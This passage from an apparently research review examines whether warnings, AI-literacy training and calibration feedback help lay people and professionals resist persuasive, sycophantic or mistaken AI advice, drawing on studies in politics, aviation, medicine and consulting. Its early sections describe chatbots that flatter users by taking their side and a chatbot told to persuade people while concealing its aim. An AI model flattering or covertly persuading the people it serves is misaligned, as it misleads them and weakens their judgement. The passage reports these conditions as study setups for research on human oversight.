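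Marvel and Ju (2026) studied the same question in political discussions in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*. Ibrahim and colleagues report that warning labels in that study did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes. Overconfidence is more relevant to professional work than willingness to apologise, because a physician who is too sure of a diagnosis may not order the test that would overturn it.

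### Warnings that did weaken persuasion

Other experiments have had much better results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two studies with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their view on a political topic before and after talking to an AI instructed to change that view. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning groups changed their attitudes 48% less than the control groups (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

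That percentage corresponds to a modest difference in points. Pooled across both studies, the warnings reduced attitude change by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. In the second study, some participants also learnt which side the AI would argue for, but this was not detectably more effective than the general warning.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested two kinds of disclosure with 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label, so the label made no practical difference. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position to argue for, the method to use and the order to conceal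 its aim.

The plain label failed because people knew they were talking to an AI without it. Nearly 98% of those who saw the label remembered it afterwards, but 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the group with no label, knew they had talked to an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI. In both this experiment and the one on personal disputes, that information alone did not reduce the AI's influence.

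People who were told about the chatbot's instructions argued back more in their own minds, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Yet about half of the persuasive effect remained, even though they had seen an explicit order to persuade them and to hide that intent. They may have corrected too little, or found some of the arguments good. The experiment can't distinguish the two because policy questions have no agreed right answer.

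The direction in which the AI pushes likely explains why a warning halved political persuasion but did so little against sycophancy. Orchinik and Rand had their AI argue against each participant's initial position, except for people near the middle of the scale, whose direction was random. Participants could resist it just by keeping their original position. The chatbot in the dispute experiment told people they were in the right, so resisting it meant considering that they might have been wrong. A warning gives people a reason to discount the AI's argument, but if the AI agreed with them, discounting its argument leaves their original opinion intact.

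This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Both persuasion experiments measured attitudes before and after the chat, which makes small effects easier to detect, while Ibrahim and colleagues measured outcomes only afterwards. The disclosure that worked best also quoted specific instructions, whereas the sycophancy banners described what the chatbot "may" do.

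None of these experiments shows that people became better at telling good arguments from bad. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. But the estimated fall was 0.8 points, with a confidence interval that extends to a fall of 2.4 points, about the size of the warning's effect on attitudes. Measuring general trust is also a poor substitute for testing people on a mix of sound and flawed AI claims. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical.

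A warning that appeals to party loyalty may make people more sceptical without making them more discerning. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which some Americans read a general caution that AI can be biased, while others read that the model leaned against their own party. As the title states, people are less persuaded by an AI they think is biased. A partisan who reads that the model leans against her party has a reason to dismiss whatever it tells her about economic policy, including true statements.

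### From lay opinions to expert judgement

The participants in these experiments were lay people, and most were discussing personal disputes or politics. An expert evaluator can usually check an answer against something, such as a scan for a radiologist or a ledger for an auditor. The people in the dispute experiment had only their own memory of an argument and an AI that took their side. A warning could therefore help an expert by prompting her to check, which they couldn't do. Checking would improve her discrimination between right and wrong answers, whereas discounting the AI's answers would only raise her threshold for accepting them. The persuasion experiments recorded whether people argued back, which is different from looking up a fact.

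How a warning affects an expert probably also depends on whether the AI disagrees with her. Suppose a physician suspects pneumonia and the AI confidently suggests heart failure. The persuasion experiments give some reason to expect a warning would help her keep her own diagnosis. That is useful if she is right, but experts already tend to reject good advice that contradicts their first diagnosis, and a warning could make this worse.

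Now suppose the AI agrees that it is pneumonia and compliments her on spotting it. This case is closer to the dispute experiment, and a warning that the AI tends to agree with people would probably do little. She may think a little less of the AI but remain just as sure of her diagnosis. Rechecking the scan would mean checking her own opinion as well as the AI's, so the warning would have to make her doubt herself.

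Repeated exposure may also make warnings less effective in professional work. Participants in these experiments had one conversation each, whereas a radiologist may see the same banner hundreds of times a week. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a disclosure's effect may weaken as people get used to it.

### Instructing flight crews about automation bias

Research on cockpit automation tests the effect of instruction more directly, although a cockpit alert has no warmth and makes no argument. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is following an automated directive that other information contradicts, such as shutting down an engine because of a false fire warning. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it.

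In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared people working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flight task, under different instructions. Training specifically about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Working in pairs reduced neither. The participants were students, not experts, and the automated aid did not have a persuasive manner.

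Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then tested professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001). They tried explicit training about the bias and, separately, on-screen prompts to verify automated information. Neither had a detectable effect on errors. Professional crews are hard to recruit in large numbers, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, of the two studies, this one is closer to an expert evaluator's situation, and its result was less encouraging.

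A failure to notice could explain the students' results. An explicit instruction to shut down an engine gives a trained person a reason to remember the warning and check, but she has no such reminder when the automation gives no alert. Similarly, an auditor who has learnt that AI summaries can be overconfident may question a bold claim about revenue but may never think about a liability that the summary left out. A confident, fluent summary could make the omission harder to notice, though neither flight study tested this.

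Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be aware of automation bias and able to interpret the output correctly and override it. A provider that only tells overseers about automation bias would be using the method that failed with professional crews. The duty does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

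### General strategies and specific knowledge in medicine

Medical educators have tried to go beyond raising awareness of bias by teaching cognitive forcing strategies, which are deliberate checks that interrupt a first impression. For example, a physician might look for a second fracture after finding one, or ask what else could explain the symptoms before settling on a diagnosis.

In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino and colleagues compared medical students who learnt cognitive forcing strategies during an emergency medicine rotation with students who did not, 191 in all. The test cases were designed to provoke two biases: stopping the search after one finding, and favouring a diagnosis that comes easily to mind. The teaching did not reduce diagnostic errors from either bias.

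The students may not have used the strategies when they needed them. Or they may have used them without benefit, because asking "what else could this be?" only helps someone who can think of the alternatives and knows which findings would separate them. Medical students often can't, so the result may underestimate how much the same teaching would help experienced physicians. The trial did not involve AI or persuasive presentation, and its participants were not yet experts.

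In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), Mamede and colleagues tried supplying the missing knowledge to 91 second-year internal medicine residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. The residents first diagnosed written cases of diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. They compared the possible diagnoses and received feedback, which drew attention to the findings that distinguish the diseases. A week later, the researchers biased them towards either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. The residents then diagnosed new cases that resembled these two diseases but were something else.

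On the cases that the researchers had tried to bias, residents with the relevant training scored 0.40 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with 0.24 for those without it (a difference of 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.27). On the other cases, residents with the training scored 0.36 and those without it scored 0.41, a difference that could easily be chance. The training therefore seems to have protected residents against the bias without raising their overall accuracy, though trained residents still got most of the biased cases wrong.

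The trained residents may simply have become suspicious of the obvious diagnosis. The test can't fully rule this out, because the tempting diagnosis was always wrong and residents lost nothing by rejecting it. But they had to name the correct disease to score, and rejecting hepatitis wasn't enough to identify it. Better knowledge of the alternatives is a more natural explanation. Including some real cases of hepatitis would have shown whether trained residents could still recognise it.

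The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that specific knowledge may work where general awareness does not. Sherbino and colleagues tested students, while Mamede and colleagues tested qualified physicians, and the two studies used different cases. The residents also practised on diagnoses and received feedback, and the practice may partly explain their advantage. Practice might help general debiasing too, as in games that let players make a biased judgement and then explain the mistake to them.

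There is still good reason to expect a difference. A physician who knows about automation bias knows that any diagnosis from an AI may be wrong, but this doesn't help her tell which ones are. Knowing which finding separates two similar diseases does help. If the AI confidently suggests hepatitis and she knows which blood result would count against it, she can check that result and use it to accept or reject the diagnosis, regardless of the AI's tone.

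This kind of teaching takes a lot of work because trainers have to anticipate which diseases physicians will confuse. Mamede and colleagues could do so because they wrote both the training cases and the test. A hospital that uses a language model faces a much wider range of errors, including ones no physician would make, such as naming a part of the brain that doesn't exist. The hospital could collect the mistakes its system makes most often and teach the findings that expose them, but it would have to revise the list whenever the supplier updated the model.

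## Do courses in using AI make professionals better at catching its errors?

Mamede and colleagues taught residents to tell one disease from another. Most courses for professionals instead teach about the AI, including how to write a prompt (the instructions and material a user gives it). An employer can give the same course to employees in every specialty.

### Using a tool and checking it

Courses in using AI often teach two skills together. One is using the AI well, which means giving it the right documents, saying clearly what is wanted and asking again when the first answer is poor. The other is checking whether an answer is sound, for instance by tracing a figure back to the accounts.

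A course can improve professionals' results by teaching them to use AI better, without making them better at catching its errors. Suppose 30 of an AI's 100 outputs are flawed and an evaluator accepts 30% of the flawed ones, or 9. If better prompts cut the number of flawed outputs to 15, she accepts only 4 or 5, although she is no better at spotting flaws. Higher scores after a course therefore don't show that trainees have become better at checking.

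Better prompts also help only if the model can do the task. If it can't, they may make its wrong answer more convincing, and someone who has recently learnt how much the tool can do may be less inclined to look for the mistake.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in 2026, reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who used the spring 2023 version of GPT-4. The experiment randomly assigned training and then gave some of the consultants a task that the AI got wrong. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven limit of what AI can do, so AI may be able to do only one of two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant.

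About half the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, a task within GPT-4's ability. The other 373 had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would fail. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion. GPT-4 tended to get the case wrong even when it had all the material.

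For each task, consultants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering. The overview consisted of videos and documents that explained and illustrated effective ways to use GPT-4. The paper describes no practice in finding errors.

| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct brand recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
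| Average time on the brand task | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Coherence of the brand recommendation (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Quality of work on the shoe task (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

On the brand task, 20 of the 129 consultants without AI gave the wrong recommendation, compared with 35 of the 119 with GPT-4 and 50 of the 125 who also had the overview. Both AI groups did worse than the unaided group by more than chance can plausibly explain. The difference between the two AI groups is less certain, with a p-value between 0.08 and 0.10 depending on which other factors the researchers adjusted for. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the two error rates runs from about 22 percentage points worse with the overview to 1 point better. The overview is therefore unlikely to have helped consultants avoid the error by much, but the evidence that it did harm is only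 suggestive.

On the shoe task, the overview helped slightly, and the difference was significant at the 5% level. We would expect both results if the overview made consultants rely more on GPT-4, which would help when its work was good and hurt when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, the overview would have shifted their acceptance threshold without changing their discrimination. The experiment can't confirm this, because GPT-4's usual answer to the brand case was wrong and the shoe task had no single right answer.

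The time saved fits the same explanation. Consultants with GPT-4 alone finished the brand task 6.8 minutes sooner than the unaided group, and those with the overview finished 11.5 minutes sooner. The difference between the two AI groups was clearly significant. Consultants had little reason to hurry, because the firm doesn't reward people for finishing before a deadline. It would commend the top fifth of performers to their supervisors and withhold a credit towards bonuses from the bottom 5%. Consultants may have missed the clues because they read the interviews too quickly, or they may have finished quickly because they already believed GPT-4's answer.

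This trial randomly assigned some professionals to training, but it didn't vary the manner of GPT-4's answers. The participants were early in their careers, and the researchers acknowledge that using only one task beyond the model's ability is a limitation. A current model might well solve the brand case, which would make the 60% figure out of date, but professionals would still have to catch the newer model's errors.

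The two AI groups on the brand task had 244 members, the same number that appears in some accounts of the study of consultants questioning GPT-4. If the group members and the consultants are the same people, the brand case had a correct answer, contrary to what Downes suspected.

### Graders who did not know the answer

The researchers also had graders score each brand recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence, without telling them which brand was correct. The graders were business students with grading experience and consultants from the firm who had not taken part.

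Wrong recommendations written without AI scored 5.3 on average. Using GPT-4 raised that score by about 1.8 points, and using GPT-4 with the overview raised it by about 1.4. Wrong recommendations written with AI therefore scored roughly 7, higher than the 6.0 average for correct ones written without it. These estimates are rough because only 105 consultants gave a wrong recommendation.

Nobody had asked the graders to judge which brand was right, so they were not fooled about it. A partner who reviews a junior consultant's work may be in much the same position. She hasn't studied the case, and a well-argued page is her main evidence. If she treats coherence as a sign of careful analysis, AI makes that sign less reliable. Training the junior consultant to write better prompts doesn't make it more reliable, and the partner may not know that the consultant used AI.

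Among the wrong recommendations, those from the overview group were not detectably more coherent than those from the group with GPT-4 alone (p = 0.53). This is slight evidence against one explanation for the overview's poor result, that better prompts led to more polished mistakes, although the graders saw what the consultants wrote and not the answers GPT-4 had given them.

### Physicians after a 20-hour course

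A longer course that covers checking might do better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with errors inserted for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced by Veeva, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. Three physicians who did not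 know each participant's group then scored the diagnoses, the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with the inserted errors scored 73.3%. The preprint reports a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment, too large to be plausibly due to chance. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the errors.

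These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no inserted error. If both groups did equally well on unaltered cases, the second group put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the altered ones, a drop of 23 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so, and the errors could not have misled the rest, who never saw them. Still, the 62% estimate suggests that many physicians either caught the error or never relied on the advice.

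The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it can't show whether the training made them less so, because both groups had taken the course. Untrained physicians given the same errors might have lost 30 points instead of 14, or they might have lost 14 too. A later trial of reliability cues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also enrolled only AI-trained physicians, so it can't measure the effect of training either.

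In a reply to the 44-physician trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A physician may also do worse after reading a mistaken referral letter than a correct one, but that would not be automation bias. To show that the AI had a special influence, the trial's researchers would have needed another group who received the same wrong recommendations from a colleague or a textbook.

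The reply is persuasive about what caused the drop. The cause matters less to a hospital deciding whether it can rely on physicians to catch an AI's errors, since patients are harmed either way, but it does affect what a course should teach. If physicians defer to AI because they think it is unusually reliable, lessons about its limits could help. If any plausible wrong suggestion misleads them, they may benefit more from the kind of teaching that Mamede and colleagues tried, which would also help them with wrong suggestions in referral letters. The trial also didn't vary how the advice was phrased, so we can't know from it whether a hesitant version of the same errors would have done less damage.

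### Higher scores with AI after training

Other studies of trained physicians report large benefits from AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians in Pakistan took AI training before the researchers randomly gave half of them access to a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% per case and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the researchers detected no difference in the time the two groups took.

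Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had earlier tested access to a model without such a course. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that their 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. Training may not explain why the two trials had different results, because physicians without AI scored far lower in the Pakistani trial, which left those with access much more room to improve. The trials also took place in different settings, and neither randomised training.

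It is better to compare how far physicians fell short of the model working alone. In the Pakistani trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could use it. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, it scored 16 points higher than physicians without access and about 14 points higher than those with access. Trained physicians therefore still missed much of the model's benefit, and only slightly less of it than untrained ones did. They may have rejected sound advice. They may also have been busy and written less than the model, which would have lowered their scores because the Pakistani trial gave credit for evidence for and against each diagnosis.

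*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (2026) reports a larger study, but its results are harder to interpret. 326 physicians from 39 countries took a test of clinical decisions before and after a 1.5-hour online course. The course included instructions to evaluate the AI's answers and reasoning carefully instead of accepting them as they were. The physicians' average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who reached the pass mark of 80% rose from 6.4% to 58.6%.

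However, the physicians could use GPT-4 only on the second test, so the gain might have come entirely from the AI. A physician who copied every answer might have improved as much as one who checked them all. The researchers thought a control group without the course was impractical because the course was the main incentive to take part. They could have kept that incentive by giving everyone the course but having a random half take the AI-assisted test before it. Dropout is another problem, since fewer than 20% of eligible physicians completed the study, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than most.

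None of these studies measured whether a course made physicians better at telling the AI's sound answers from its flawed ones. Apart from the experiment at Boston Consulting Group, no trial published in 2026 appears to have randomly assigned professionals to AI-literacy training.

### A short lesson and a longer workshop for students

The most direct tests of teaching people about AI's limits come from schools. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 final-year students in Estonia to read one of two texts. The control text briefly introduced ChatGPT. The other text, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. All the students then solved eight math puzzles, each with a recommendation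 from ChatGPT, which they could use or ignore. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the correct ones, compared with 19.1% in the control group (p = 0.025). The text apparently made students more reluctant to accept any answer (c calculated from the pooled rates is about −0.15, compared with −0.51 in the control group), and they may have become worse at telling right from wrong (d′ is about 0.37, compared with 0.73).

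Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains the result, because such an aversion should also have made students accept fewer wrong answers. The estimated acceptance rate for wrong answers did fall by seven points, though, and a real drop of that size could easily go undetected in a study of 36 students. The study is also too small to establish that students got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

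More thinking time may not solve the problem. Students who took longer over recommendations rejected more of them, whether the recommendations were correct or wrong. Across both groups, students rejected wrong recommendations 69 times but found the correct solution in only 22 of those cases. Experts should be better at finding the correct solution, which is one reason to be cautious about applying the result to professionals.

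Other studies have been more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made participants less likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to reject correct advice. They also cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended as those who were extremely familiar with it. The study compared clinicians who already differed in other ways, so it can't show that teaching the first group about machine learning would make them behave like the second.

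A longer lesson with practice also had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils at a French middle school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. These pupils learned how language models fail and practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and deciding whether to continue. Two days later, both groups solved science problems with an AI. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information and so tended to produce poor answers.

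Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group, while both groups accepted good prompts at about the same rate. When workshop pupils did use an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the control group. Their judgements of whether the AI's answers were correct matched the quality of the prompts more closely. Their final answers were modestly better, scoring 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

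The workshop's effect on d′ was less clear. Workshop pupils had a d′ of 0.53 and the others 0.28, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). Here d′ measured how well pupils separated good prompts from incomplete ones, not sound answers from flawed ones. Which classes attended depended on school timetables, and the analysis excluded 27 workshop pupils who were absent from the test. The remaining workshop pupils may have been more diligent or better at science to begin with.

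The workshop may have done better because its pupils practised checking, while the Estonian students only read about limitations. But the studies differ in many other ways, including the pupils' ages and the tasks, so comparing them can't show whether practice made the difference. Neither study included experts or varied how confident or warm the answers sounded.

### Does training raise confidence faster than skill?

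One explanation for the disappointing results is that a course makes people feel confident using AI before they can catch its errors. A consultant who has watched videos about prompting may think she would notice a bad answer, and so stop checking for one.

After the 1.5-hour course, physicians thought AI was more accurate and felt more willing to use it in patient care, but the study didn't test how well they caught its errors. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated their own performance, and those who knew more about AI overestimated it more. This study again compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and confident people may be more likely to learn about AI.

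Other evidence counts against this explanation. Puppart and Aru found that students who had the lesson were no more confident in their answers than the control group, with average ratings of 3.58 and 3.67 out of 5. The students who had the lesson also became more likely to reject ChatGPT's advice, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about how language models are trained scored higher on AI literacy than a control group, but rated their ability to recognise AI persuasion about the same, at 5.53 compared with 5.42.

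Confidence can also rise without training. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People who had its advice were right 9% of the time, compared with 27% for those without AI, yet they were more confident. If a trial finds that trainees are overconfident, researchers therefore need to compare them with an untrained group using the same AI. Otherwise, they may blame the course for an effect of the advice.

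The experiment at Boston Consulting Group had such a group, but its published results don't include the consultants' confidence in their answers. The results fit a simpler explanation at least as well as overconfidence. The overview may have taught consultants to get more out of GPT-4, so they relied on it more, including on a task where they should have relied on it less. The difference matters to an employer because overconfident consultants need to find out how often they miss errors, while consultants who have merely learnt to use GPT-4 more need to learn which tasks to do without it.

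## Does calibration feedback help experts decide when to trust an AI?

An evaluator who seldom learns whether her verdicts were right can't know how many errors she misses. Calibration feedback shows her whether each verdict was right alongside how sure she was of it. The hope is that knowing how reliable her own judgment is will also help her decide when to trust an AI.

### Three things called calibration

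Strictly, calibration means that a person's confidence in her own judgement matches how often she is right. If she is 80% sure of each of many verdicts, about 80% of them should be right. Some researchers also speak of calibrated trust in an AI, meaning that a person's opinion of the system matches its overall record. Others use the term to mean that she relies more on the answers that are more likely to be right.

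Knowing how often an AI is right may not help an evaluator decide which of its answers to trust. Suppose 80 of an AI's 100 answers are sound, and an evaluator who knows this accepts 80 of them at random. She will accept about 64 sound answers and 16 flawed ones, and correctly reject about 4 flawed ones. That makes about 68 correct decisions, compared with 80 if she had accepted every answer.

An expert's overall trust in an AI can also become outdated. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first 10 suggestions were always correct, to make the system seem credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A radiologist who judged the system by its first 10 suggestions would have trusted it too much for the rest of the experiment.

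### Scoring a person's confidence

The usual measure of stated confidence is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = mean of (stated probability − outcome)²

For an evaluator, the outcome is 1 if her verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of each of 20 verdicts and gets 14 right, or 70%. She is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Each right verdict adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so her score is (14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81) ÷ 20 = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time.

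The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, we group her verdicts by the confidence she stated. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated confidence in each group and the share she got right, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share right and her overall share right. It is high if she is right much more often when she feels sure. Both averages give larger groups more weight. Uncertainty is her overall share right multiplied by her share wrong.

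The table shows how her score could improve without any change in her 20 verdicts.

| Reviewer | Stated confidence | Verdicts right | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 90% on all 20 | 14 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Lowers her confidence throughout | 70% on all 20 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Knows which verdicts are doubtful | 90% on 10, 50% on 10 | 9 and 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

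If she learns to say 70% for every verdict, she is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which six verdicts are wrong. In the last row, five of her six errors are among the ten verdicts she doubts, so a colleague who rechecked only those ten would see most of her errors. Her discrimination (d′) is the same in all three rows because she accepts and rejects the same outputs. Better calibration therefore doesn't make her better at spotting flaws, though it can show her when to ask for help.

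Twenty verdicts are also too few to measure her overconfidence precisely. If she got 14 right, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, so her overconfidence could be anywhere from 5 to 42 points.

### What feedback taught people before AI

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after each session. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. This is encouraging for an employer with little time, if it can find 200 cases with known answers.

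Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared feedback on people's own performance with teaching about the subject they were judging. Feedback improved only calibration, and teaching improved only discrimination. The result fits the trial by Mamede and colleagues, in which residents resisted a tempting diagnosis after learning which findings would rule it out.

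The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community, had more success with a single course that took less than an hour. The course taught volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported that the training improved both calibration and resolution. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones over four years. But the tournament scored the untrained forecasters too, so these gains reflect the course rather than feedback. The questions also had clear answers within months, and the forecasters didn't have to judge a persuasive adviser.

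### Why feedback might weaken a confident tone

When an evaluator disagrees with an AI, she has to weigh her own confidence against the AI's. If she has only a vague idea of how reliable she is, she may defer to the AI because it sounds sure. A radiologist who knows she was right in 47 of her last 50 readings of a certain kind has a reason to trust her own judgment when she disagrees with an AI that calls a finding "clearly benign".

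But the same feedback could make an overconfident evaluator easier to sway. Suppose the reviewer in the table learns that she is right 70% of the time, and an AI then contradicts her, sounding almost certain. If she goes with whoever seems surer, she will now go with the AI. That is sensible only if the AI is usually right when it sounds certain, and she can't learn that from a record of her own verdicts. She would need a similar record of the AI's confident answers.

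Either record requires someone to find out the right answer. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but an auditor may not learn of a misstatement for years. Flaws may also be so rare that an evaluator learns little about how she handles them. If 2% of an AI's answers are flawed, she has to review a hundred to see about two. If nobody checks the outputs she rejects, she won't find out which were sound.

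Often there is no agreed answer. A company that employs raters to compare two essays or two business plans may only be able to check each rater against the others. If most raters prefer an assured tone, the rest will learn from this feedback to prefer it too.

### Feedback on self-confidence

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested feedback on self-confidence in AI-assisted decisions. All the participants were lay people recruited online. They read profiles giving details such as age, education and occupation, and guessed whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

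One of the experiments compared three ways of trying to improve calibration among 241 people working without AI. Some participants had to say why their answer might be wrong before rating their confidence. Others bet coins on their answers, and the researchers later converted the coins into a small bonus. The feedback group first worked through 20 extra cases, learning the true answer after each one and then seeing a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. Feedback and having to say why an answer might be wrong both improved calibration, but betting did not. The control group had the worst calibration, yet it considered its confidence more appropriate than either improved group considered theirs, so people apparently can't tell that they need this training.

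In a further experiment, 117 people answered 20 questions, saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final decision. A randomly chosen 57 of them received feedback beforehand. They were better calibrated and more accurate than the control group, both before and after seeing the AI's answer. They were wrong less often when the AI was right, but they followed the AI's wrong answers about as often as the control group did.

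They also didn't do significantly better on the questions where they had first disagreed with the AI, which suggests that they hadn't become much better at choosing between its answer and their own. Much of their advantage came from better first answers: 78% were right, compared with 75% of the AI's answers. The 20 extra cases with true answers may have taught them about incomes as well as about themselves, so the training mixed the two kinds of training that Stone and Opel had separated. Being more careful probably helped too, since the people who placed bets in the earlier experiment also became more accurate, without those extra cases.

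The most relevant result for resisting a confident tone is a side effect of the feedback. When participants disagreed with the AI, those who had received feedback more often chose the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. This reduced errors when the AI was sure and right or unsure and wrong, but increased them when it was sure and wrong or unsure and right. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the AI's confidence is calibrated before calibrating people's.

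The experiment is weak evidence about confident errors in particular. The AI was highly confident on ten of the 20 questions and right on nine of them. It was less confident on the other ten and right on six. Only one of the seven mismatches was a confident wrong answer, and the other six were right answers given with low confidence. The AI was also a simple statistical model whose percentages were accurate by design. A language model's assured wording isn't guaranteed to match its accuracy, and the experiment didn't vary wording.

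*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) proposes shaping people's self-confidence to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. To do this case by case, a system would need a good estimate of whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right. Showing evaluators that estimate might work better than adjusting their confidence.

### Showing people that they overestimate themselves

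In Ma and colleagues' experiments, people rated their confidence case by case, whereas the 249 lay participants in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) estimated their total score after each batch of questions. They answered two batches of six logic questions with advice from an AI that was right on four questions in each batch. Between the batches, everyone answered four more questions, but only those assigned to a tutorial learnt the correct answers and why their own wrong choices were wrong.

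People who overestimated their score on the first batch switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who had estimated their score accurately. Lowering the first group's opinion of their own ability might therefore help them accept good advice, but an evaluator who is already too deferential has the opposite problem.

The tutorial seemed to improve self-assessment. Among the 87 people who took it after misjudging their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The tutorial's apparent effects on reliance depended on whether people had first overestimated or underestimated themselves.

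| Outcome, before and after the tutorial | Overestimated themselves | Underestimated themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
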